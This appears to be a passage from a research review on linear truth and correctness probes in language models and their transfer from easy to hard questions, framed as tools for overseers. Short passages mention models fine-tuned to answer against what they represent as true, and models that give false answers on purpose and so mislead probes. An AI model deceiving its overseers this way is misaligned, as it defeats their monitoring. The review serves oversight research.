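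Fine-tuning at first seemed to transfer surprisingly well. LLaMA-30B reached 75% on hard Raven matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, after training on easy ones. After training on Python programming instructions, it reached 84% on questions about US history. But the models had largely learned to prefer responses with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. Good responses usually have low perplexity, so this preference looks like an understanding of instructions until a test separates the two. In one such test, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. Models fine-tuned on ordinary pairs of responses often failed when a prompt offered a reward for the wrong answer.

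Clymer and colleagues designed a measure that gives no credit for this preference. They call it differential elicitation:

DE = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*

*S* is accuracy on the target after training on the source. *Z* is the accuracy of always picking the less surprising response, with no training. *T* is the best accuracy that any of seven methods reaches with up to 650 examples from the target, which estimates what the model is capable of. If *Z* is 60%, *S* is 75% and *T* is 90%, the DE is 15/90, or 0.17, although training on the source achieves half of the possible 30-point gain. DE values are therefore lower than SGR values for the same result.

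The seven methods include LoRA fine-tuning and mass mean shift, which uses the difference-in-means direction between good and bad responses. When Clymer and colleagues had examples from the target, LoRA was the best method for 81% of the data sets and mass mean shift for 13%. When they had only source examples, mass mean shift and several other methods that use internal representations modestly beat LoRA on average on the 15 most difficult pairs. But these methods were close to random guessing or worse on six of the 15.

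The internal method compares less favourably on easy-to-hard transfer alone. The benchmark pairs easy general instructions with hard ones, based on the Alpaca dataset, and easy programming tasks with hard ones.

| Easy-to-hard pair | DE for LoRA | DE for mass mean shift |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Programming tasks | −0.06 | −0.09 |

LoRA beat mass mean shift on both, by at most two or three points of accuracy. On the programming tasks, both methods did worse than picking the less surprising response, which requires no training. The average advantage of mass mean shift must therefore come from other kinds of shift, such as those where the source data don't separate following an instruction from sounding like a typical person on the internet.

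Under the benchmark's rules, methods may also use only one target example at a time, so probes can't improve by finding structure in the whole set of hard questions, as label-free probes do. Clymer and colleagues excluded such methods because the benchmark's targets pair clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, which would make the structure unrealistically easy to find.

### Why a probe can beat the model's own answer

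Hase and colleagues found that the probe beat the untrained model on every set, by 2.0 to 6.4 points. But the probe had 160 labelled questions and the untrained model had none, so the gap doesn't show that the model knows more than it writes. With ten examples in the prompt, the model's own answers beat the probe. A fairer test of hidden knowledge would give both methods the same labels.

A probe can also beat the model's answers by being better calibrated, without containing more information about which answers are right. If a score is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements that score 0.7 are true. Language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and training a probe on labels corrects this. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the models' output probabilities and found that, in many cases, the probes did better because they were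 better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct. In some cases the two methods succeeded on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy.

Villuri and colleagues' test on Qwen3-0.6B shows how to separate the two explanations. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, a gain due entirely to calibration. But moving the threshold doesn't change AUROC, so it can't explain why the probe ranked the conclusions better than the model's yes-or-no margin did (AUROC 0.964 against 0.887). This advantage could come from information that the model doesn't use in its answer, or from a pattern in the test data that the probe learned from its labels.

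*Inside-Out* (2025) measures a model's knowledge of a factual question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. Scores from hidden states ranked the answers better, which the paper interprets as knowledge that the model's outputs do not show. A general bias towards yes or towards high probabilities can't produce this result, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. The paper is about recalling facts, not transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

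In the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, a third cause is fine-tuning, which trained them to write an answer other than the one they represent as true. Better calibration does not help when the model confidently prefers the false answer. In this case, a probe may keep its advantage even if the prompt includes more examples.

### Code correctness in newer models

Llama-2-70b dates from 2023, and newer models are trained to answer questions without examples. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared probes with other signals on two newer open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They had each model write ten programs for every problem, then showed it each program and asked for a one-word answer on whether it was correct. They ran the test suite to find out which programs worked.

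They predicted both program correctness, which is whether the program passes its tests, and verdict correctness, which is whether the model's yes or no about the program was right. Both models were mediocre judges, with balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good programs accepted and the share of bad programs rejected) between 57% and 74%.

The simplest signal is confidence, the probability the model gives to "Yes" (for program correctness) or to its own verdict (for verdict correctness). It needs labels only to set one parameter. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its verdict. Campos and colleagues trained it on 512 examples of each class and chose its layer without data from the new setting.

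The two benchmarks are LiveCodeBench (LCB in the table), which contains programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench (BCB), which contains practical tasks that call software libraries. BigCodeBench is harder for both models. Qwen3-Coder's programs passed 55% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 40% on BigCodeBench, and those of gpt-oss passed 80% and 46%. Training on LiveCodeBench and testing on BigCodeBench therefore means going from easier to harder problems, although the type of problem also changes. The table gives the AUROC of both signals.

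| Target and model | Signal | LCB to LCB | LCB to BCB | BCB to BCB | BCB to LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 |
| Program, Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Program, gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.721 |
| Program, gpt-oss | Probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 |
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
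| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | Probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss | Probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |

When training and test problems came from the same benchmark, the probe beat confidence in seven of the eight comparisons. When they came from different benchmarks, it beat confidence only once, by 0.006, and Campos and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same experiment can differ by 0.02. The probe's score for predicting whether the gpt-oss verdicts were right fell from 0.829 on LiveCodeBench to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, which is no better than guessing.

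Part of each drop occurs because the benchmark is harder, not because the probe transfers poorly. For program correctness in Qwen3-Coder, the probe trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.656 on BigCodeBench, but a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688. Confidence scored 0.650 with almost no training. The SGR from these AUROCs would be 0.006/0.038, or 0.16. For gpt-oss, the same calculation gives −73 because the probe trained on BigCodeBench beat confidence by just 0.001. That makes the ratio useless for gpt-oss, but the AUROCs show that labels from the easier benchmark did not help.

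Changing the programming language hurt the probe less. The researchers trained on one language and tested on another, using the same contest problems in Python, C++ and Java. For program correctness in Qwen3-Coder, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790, compared with 0.755 for confidence. In gpt-oss it fell from 0.859 to 0.693, compared with 0.691 for confidence. For verdict correctness in gpt-oss, the probe still scored higher than confidence, at 0.668 compared with 0.536.

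Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They ran the model on two programs, replaced part of the hidden state in the first run with the corresponding part from the second, and found six directions for which this most often gave the first run the verdict of the second. In predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was correct, a probe that used only these six directions had an AUROC of 0.728 after a change of language, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe and 0.48 to 0.61 for probes on six random directions. The method had no consistent advantage in gpt-oss, in predicting whether the program was correct, or after a change of benchmark.

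These AUROCs also overstate how well the signals judge individual programs. The AUROCs are computed across different problems, so a probe can score well by recognising which problems the model usually fails. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 after a change of language, and confidence scored best for Qwen3-Coder. They also fitted a probe to the hidden state just before the model began to write the program. For Qwen3-Coder, this early probe had an AUROC of 0.891 in the language it was trained on, against 0.886 for the probe applied after the program was finished. For gpt-oss, the early probe did much worse, at 0.720 against 0.851, so gpt-oss's hidden states did contain information about the program itself.

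The one-word verdict probably puts gpt-oss at a disadvantage, since it normally reasons at length before it answers. On 498 programs, letting it reason raised its balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% and the AUROC of its confidence from 0.68 to 0.73. That AUROC is still below the probe's 0.859 when the language stayed the same, but above its 0.693 when the language changed. The reasoning took a median of about 1,100 extra tokens per program, whereas the probe reads a hidden state the model has already computed.

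## Questions that need several steps

Campos and colleagues moved to programming problems that were both harder and of a different type, so they couldn't isolate the effect of difficulty. A question can also be harder than another on the same subject because it takes more steps to answer. An overseer would meet many such questions, since a claim can take a lot of work to check even when every fact behind it is simple. Poulis and colleagues built tasks that add one step at a time, then trained probes on the shorter tasks and tested them on the longer ones.

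### Nine tasks with a countable number of steps

All six factual tasks require knowing which country each city is in. The three arithmetic tasks use whole numbers below 100. The table gives one true statement of each form.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Conjunction | It is the case both that the city of Lyon is in France and the city of Hamburg is in Germany. |
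| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Cairo, Lima. |
| Counting over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Italy and 1 in Norway: Rome, Oslo, Milan, Cairo, Lima, Boston. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
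| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

If a model can locate each city individually, missing knowledge can't explain a failure on a longer list. The false equations are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate usually won't show that they are false. Each task has 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true, and Poulis and colleagues kept 30% for testing.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2b-it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it. The numbers below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the probes transferred poorly to the longer counting tasks in all four models.

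### Facts in early layers, sums in late ones

Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression probe at each of the model's 32 layers. For single facts, negations, conjunctions and two-city counting, the probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers on. For arithmetic and for counting over five or six cities, the probes could detect truth only in much later layers. This is probably because a model can retrieve a city's country in one step but must finish one sum before using the result in the next. Poulis and colleagues suspect that two-city counting behaves like the easy tasks because the model can skip counting and check whether both cities are in the named country, much as it would for a conjunction.

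Probes trained only on simple statements can fail in early layers. A probe trained on single facts was nearly perfect on other single facts from layer 4 on, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked them almost exactly backwards. This would happen if the probe only detected whether the city and country in a statement belong together, because "not" doesn't change that. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

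Poulis and colleagues traced the change by measuring two directions, a stable one that separates true from false whatever the wording and one that flips when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and from layer 16 the stable direction dominated. On single facts, the earliest-informative-layer rule of Mallen and colleagues would pick a layer at or near layer 4, where the probe fails on negation. This failure would not show up in training unless the data included negated sentences.

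### From one fact to a count

In the main transfer tests, which use layer 25, a probe trained on single facts also worked well on negations and conjunctions but did much worse on counting over five or six cities. The paper's main text excludes two-city counting from this drop, but its appendix lists it among the tasks where transfer stays low.

Training on a harder task, two-city counting, didn't help much. The probe's AUROC on five-city counting was only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city counting. With 600 test statements, the margin of error around 0.57 is about 0.05, so the transferred probe was barely better than guessing.

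To find out why longer lists were harder, Poulis and colleagues also made lists of three and four cities, and trained and tested a probe on each length. The AUROC was about 1.0 for two cities and about 0.8 for three, four and five. They conclude that the difficulty comes from having to count at all, which begins with the third city.

Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on one operation did well on new equations with one operation, worse on two and worse still on three. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

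### A different direction, or nothing to read

A low transfer score can have two causes. A linear probe may be able to read truth on the hard task, but along a direction that training on the easy task doesn't find. Or the hidden state at the token the probe reads may contain nothing about truth that a linear probe can use. Researchers can tell these apart by training a probe on the hard task.

In five-city counting, the model represents correctness along a different direction than in two-city counting. A probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, so the model represents something about whether the count is right. A probe trained on two-city lists reached only 0.57 on the same questions, which is 22% of the other probe's gain over guessing (0.07 of 0.32). An overseer with correct labels for the long lists could get the rest of that gain, but an overseer with only short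 lists has no way to find the direction.

Three-operation equations are one case where the activations contain little that a linear probe can use. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" in front of each equation, a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on other three-operation equations, with a margin of error of about 0.06. No choice of easy training data could raise a linear probe at that position much above this. The SGR would not show this low ceiling, because a transferred probe that scored 0.57 would still recover 0.07/0.09, or 78%, of the gain over 0.50.

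The 0.59 applies only to that prompt. Under the other instructions, probes trained on three-operation equations transferred well to simple facts, so those hidden states did contain something related to truth. Whether a probe can detect truth therefore depends on the prompt as well as the number of steps.

The model's own ability gives a further clue. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads an equation with three operations, it has to compute two intermediate results, combine them and compare the outcome with the proposed answer, all without writing anything down. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether their models could judge the statements correctly. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on similar tasks, once with an immediate answer and once with written reasoning first:

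| Task | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 66% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 9% | 85% |
| Counting objects | 41% | 80% |

These tasks require the model to produce an answer, which may be harder than checking a given one. But if the model almost never reaches the result without writing out the steps, the hidden state after the equation probably doesn't contain the result either, so a probe can't use it to check the proposed answer. Counting objects is in between, at 41%, which is consistent with an AUROC of 0.82 for five-city lists.

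The remedy depends on why the probe fails. If the model represents truth along a different direction on hard questions, an overseer needs more varied training data or a few correct labels for hard questions. If the model has not yet represented whether the answer is true, the overseer has to let it do more computation before applying the probe. Telling these cases apart requires labels for the hard task, which an overseer may not have.

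### Asking the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements preceded by a question such as "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the truth directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. Directions from differently worded questions were similar. A probe trained on bare statements often did worse when the question was present. Performance dropped sharply at some layers for single facts and negations, and the gap was large at every layer for counting.

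The question improved some transfers. It raised the average AUROC of a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic from 0.96 to 1.0 on single facts, negations and conjunctions. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly to those three tasks without the question and reached 0.96 with it. But an overseer needs probes that transfer in the other direction, from simple facts to arithmetic. Transfer to the longer counting tasks stayed low under every wording. In the Llama models, the question improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, while in the Gemma models it mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

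In one set of control prompts, Poulis and colleagues kept the answer cue but replaced the question with a nonsense sentence or an instruction to read the sentence. Both replacements changed the truth directions somewhat, but the pattern of transfer stayed the same as without any prompt. When they kept the question and dropped the answer cue, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. The effect therefore seems to need both a question and a position where the model is about to answer it.

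Layer 25 of 32 is fairly late, so a probe that reads it after "Answer:" may partly detect the "yes" or "no" the model is about to give. Nothing in these tests encouraged the models to answer falsely, so that answer would usually match the model's internal estimate of truth. In a model that gives false answers on purpose, better transfer of this kind could be misleading.

### Length, position and model size

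The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length. Their results limit how much length can explain, though. The probe's score on counting fell when the list grew from two cities to three, but barely changed when it grew to five. The probe transferred well to conjunctions, which are long sentences too. In arithmetic, each extra operation lengthens the equation, so the effects of length and number of steps can't be separated.

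Poulis and colleagues read only the final token, and the missing information might be at another position or spread over several. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), simple probes on Gemma 2 2B could read both the sum the model was about to write and the correct sum, and the experiments on written solutions place the probe at the equals sign. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested how much information is lost by reading a single token in long texts. They trained small non-linear probes on seven models that write out their reasoning, with up to 32 billion parameters, to predict whether a response would be harmful. Reading the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.72, while combining all tokens by taking the largest value of each feature gave 0.925. The single-token score also changed by 0.26 on average from one token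 to the next. These probes predicted harmfulness rather than truth, and a reasoning trace is much longer than an equation, so the loss for Poulis and colleagues' statements may be smaller. Still, a score of 0.59 at one token doesn't prove that the whole model lacks the information.

Model size may matter most. Larger models may be able to complete more steps before the final token, in which case probes would fail only on questions with more steps. Poulis and colleagues tested no reasoning models and no models above 9 billion parameters. They found the same limit in two model families, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one model but is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

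### Rewordings and exam questions

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* covers a wider range of sizes, from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as animals, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on negated versions. Transfer improved with the capability of the model:

| Model | Topics with transfer to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
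| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without chat or instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. The choice of layer may explain part of the trend. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B read layer 12. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, Poulis and colleagues found that the direction that flips with negation is still as strong at that layer as the one that stays stable. Probes on a later layer might have done better on the remaining two topics.

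Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to pairs of claims joined by "and" or "or". For Llama-3.1-8B, "or" was harder on three of the six topics. Both kinds of pair require the model to evaluate two facts and combine them, so the result agrees with the good transfer to conjunctions that Poulis and colleagues report.

The paper describes the transfer of the same probes to MMLU and TriviaQA as good, although Poulis and colleagues consider it the weaker result. They point out that the cause is unclear because these questions differ in subject, ambiguity and number of steps all at once. On MMLU, probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on 70% of the MMLU questions, which favours easy training data. One possible explanation is that the model doesn't know the answers to many exam questions, so their correct labels don't correspond to anything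 in its hidden states.

In a practical test on TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% of them were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. This means it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

### Probes on written reasoning

A model that writes out its steps doesn't have to hold every intermediate result within one forward pass, because it can use the results already in the text to compute the next one. For a probe, this could turn a three-operation problem into a series of one-operation problems, where probes do well. Current reasoning models also normally write out their steps.

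Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested probes on reasoning models, which often reach an answer, recheck it and try another route. They split each reasoning trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each part and compare it with the correct one. They trained a linear probe or a small network on the last-layer hidden state at the end of each part to predict whether the intermediate answer was correct, rather than whether a statement was true.

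They used GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AIME, a set of problems from a demanding American competition for secondary-school students. The next table gives the AUROC of probes trained on one set and tested on a harder one.

| Model | GSM8K to MATH | GSM8K to AIME | MATH to AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
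| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Every score is well above chance, even for transfer from school word problems to AIME. Transfer from two-city to five-city counting, without written steps, gave 0.57. The comparison is loose because the models, labels and tasks all differ, but it suggests that written reasoning makes correctness easier to detect across difficulty levels.

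The AIME scores come from very little data. The test set has only 30 problems, and Zhang and colleagues discarded traces that ran past 30,000 tokens, which probably removed some of the hardest attempts. This left 25 problems and 104 intermediate answers for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so this model's score of 0.98 is much less certain than it looks. The appendix table repeats the same in-distribution scores for every model, which contradicts the paper's chart, so readers can't use the table to tell how much worse each probe did than one trained on AIME.

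AIME isn't equally hard for all of these models either. On the training problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got 26% of its intermediate answers right and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 55% right. More reasoning also changes which problems are hard for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used a probe to estimate how hard competition problems were for gpt-oss. As the model's reasoning effort increased, these estimates agreed less with how hard the problems were for students.

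The probes' ranking of answers transferred better than their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a probe gives and the share of answers that are right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on MATH had an error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME. In training, 77% of the intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35% on AIME, so a probe that had learned to expect mostly correct answers would give probabilities that are too high. This matters because Zhang and colleagues propose stopping the model's reasoning once the probe is confident. On MATH, stopping at a probability of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. The same cut-off on AIME would probably accept many wrong answers.

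Zhang and colleagues also compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't trained to reason at length. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on MATH, and they suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the representation of correctness. The amount of data may also have contributed, since the reasoning model gave 6,259 intermediate answers to about 1,000 training problems, while a model that answers each problem once would give only about 1,000.

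In another test, the probe predicted whether the model's next answer would be correct before the model had written it. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because calling every answer correct would score about 77% if the test answers were correct as often as the training answers. The early predictions may also depend more on the question than on the model's attempt, since *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found that such probes mostly detect information about the problem.

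### False steps and wrong answers

When a solution is written out in steps, a probe can be tested on each step as well as on the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe that detects a false step can also predict a wrong answer. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and made copies with an error in one earlier step, such as a result that was off by one or ten times too large. They used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with and without its reasoning mode.

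In every case, a linear probe separated problems with a false step from those without one with an AUROC above 0.98. Goel and colleagues then looked only at the problems with a false step, where the model sometimes recovered and sometimes ended with a wrong answer. The same probe was near chance at telling these two outcomes apart, including when Qwen3-4B used its reasoning mode. A probe trained on step errors therefore can't replace one trained on answer errors, or the reverse, because the labels are different. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who trained their probes directly on whether answers were right.

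The 0.98 may also overstate how well the probe evaluates arithmetic. The AUROC for the last token was 0.5 before the first layer and about 0.9 right after it. In the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, arithmetic truth became readable only in much later layers, so the first layer is unlikely to have computed whether a sum was correct. The early signal could instead come from something odd in the altered text, such as an unusual number or unit. Goel and colleagues point out that such cues correlate with the label by design. Detection held up when they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, so the probe is unlikely to rely on a cue specific to one type of error, but it could still rely on a more general one.

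Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether probes transfer between tasks, but used a different label. They copied single hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it then answered correctly. Probes trained to predict this outcome for Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from the same task. On other tasks, they scored 0.71 if the task required the same type of reasoning and 0.65 if it didn't. Here too, probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly, scoring only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of reasoning, even though the model had written out its steps. This isn't a direct test of truth probes, because the label records whether a hidden state can lead the model to the right answer, not whether the model's own answer was right.

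## Probes that detect difficulty or familiar wording instead of truth

Zhang and colleagues' probes predicted well whether an answer in a reasoning trace was right, but a probe can do this without judging any answer. A model gets most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong, so a probe that only detects difficulty will tend to give right answers higher scores. Probes for statement truth have a similar problem if the true statements in the training data use different words from the false ones or sound more plausible. In either case, a high AUROC doesn't show that the probe detects truth, and cues such as difficulty or wording may stop predicting truth on harder questions.

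### A score that only identifies the question

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, with nine right answers, and a hard question ten times, with one right answer. A score gives every answer to the easy question a 1 and every answer to the hard question a 0, so it contains no information about any particular answer. The 10 right and 10 wrong answers form 100 pairs:

| Right answer to | Wrong answer to | Pairs | Result |
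|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Right answer scores higher |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong answer scores higher |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. If a researcher compares only answers to the same question, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

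*It's the Problem, Not the Path* gives a formula for splitting the usual, pooled AUROC into these two parts:

pooled = *λ* · within + (1 − *λ*) · between

Here *λ* is the share of pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, "within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on the rest. In the example, *λ* is 0.18, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.90. With the same "between" value, a score that ranked the answers to each question perfectly would reach 0.99, and one that ranked them backwards would still reach 0.81. If the model answers each question only once, as in many studies, *λ* is zero and the pooled AUROC does not measure how well the probe compares answers to the same question.

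This problem arises when the model writes the answers. Mallen and colleagues avoided it by choosing the proposed answers in their arithmetic statements themselves, and Hase and colleagues avoided it by comparing only options for the same question. Zhang and colleagues did neither, so their probes could have this problem.

A probe that detects difficulty is of little use to an overseer on a set of hard questions. It would give low scores to most of the answers, including the correct ones, and the overseer already knows that the questions are hard.

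### Predictions after four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early in a solution a probe can predict whether the final answer will be right. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each wrote one solution, of up to 512 tokens, to each of 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. After four tokens, a logistic regression on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. David interprets this as the model's internal assessment of its own chances of success.

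Four tokens are too few for any reasoning, but by then the model has read the whole problem. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. About 73% of its right answers came from the easy half and 82% of its wrong ones from the hard half, so a score that only identified which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. When David evaluated the halves separately, the probe had an AUROC of 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones. These lower scores may still reflect difficulty, because problems within each half also differ in difficulty and the model answered each one only once. David showed that the length of the solution so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token predict the outcome much less well, with an AUROC of at most 0.59, but neither measures how hard the problem is.

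To separate the two explanations, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* repeats the test on a public set of 128 MATH problems, each with 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the AUROC after four tokens and the AUROC of a predictor that uses neither the solution nor any hidden state.

| Predictor | Comparison | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Across all problems | 0.849 | 0.735 to 0.919 |
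| Same probe | Within each problem | 0.496 | 0.466 to 0.527 |
| Share of the problem's other 255 solutions that are right | Across all problems | 0.981 | 0.955 to 0.991 |

The probe therefore reproduced David's result across problems, but it was no better than chance at telling right from wrong solutions to the same problem at any of the ten positions tested, from 4 to 512 tokens. This comparison uses the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare, which account for 94% of all wrong solutions. The pooled AUROC also fell, to 0.59 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. The probe had apparently picked up information about the problem that fades from the last few hidden states as the model writes.

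The paper also tests how well difficulty alone predicts correctness on a larger scale, using 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. The method predicts whether each answer is right from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were right. Its AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Most published probes on reasoning traces score between 0.79 and 0.95. The same method reached 0.917 on graduate-level science questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics.

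The hidden states may still contain some information about the individual attempt. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, raised the AUROC within problems to 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed. In two of these, the wrong solutions were a quarter to a sixth as long as the right ones, so the probe may have detected that the model was answering without reasoning. The experiment also covers only early positions in one 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Zhang and colleagues read the hidden state just after an intermediate answer, when it may contain more information about the attempt. The paper predicts that their AUROCs would shrink substantially under the same controls, but does not test this.

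### Probes that read only the question

If a probe for answer correctness mainly detects properties of the question, it should work before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted a difference-in-means probe to the hidden state at the last token of the question, to separate questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong. They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on other question sets.

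Their baseline was a logistic regression on the text of the question, which they converted to a vector with an OpenAI embedding model. This classifier could use the topic and wording but not the hidden states of the model answering the question. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734 to 0.826 | 0.759 to 0.852 |
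| Country of a city | 0.732 to 0.880 | 0.663 to 0.710 |
| Birth year of a notable person | 0.680 to 0.825 | 0.583 to 0.723 |
| Country that won an Olympic gold medal | 0.586 to 0.770 | 0.568 to 0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782 to 0.858 | 0.337 to 0.528 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499 to 0.601 | 0.558 to 0.598 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a probe that scores 0.8 on finished trivia answers may be using only information in the question. On other factual questions, the text classifier lost much more accuracy than the probe, so the hidden states contain information about what a particular model will get right, and some of it carries over to new topics. The model's own stated confidence was usually a poor predictor of correctness. An exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe 0.835.

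The probe failed on GSM8K, where no method scored above 0.601 for any model. The models solved between 10.7% and 44.3% of these problems, so there were plenty of both right and wrong answers. On trivia, the probe came close to its best performance with a few thousand training questions, but its score on GSM8K stayed near chance however many it had. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction for factual correctness doesn't align with one for mathematical reasoning. David's probe did much better on mathematics, but David trained it on problems from the same set. A signal of difficulty can therefore exist in mathematics but differ from the one a probe learns from trivia.

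Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer. These cases had the lowest probe scores, below those of ordinary wrong answers, so the probe seems to track confidence. An overseer could use such a probe to decide which questions to send to a person. But the probe can't detect a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right, because it gives the same score to every answer to that question.

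### Hidden states and the finished text

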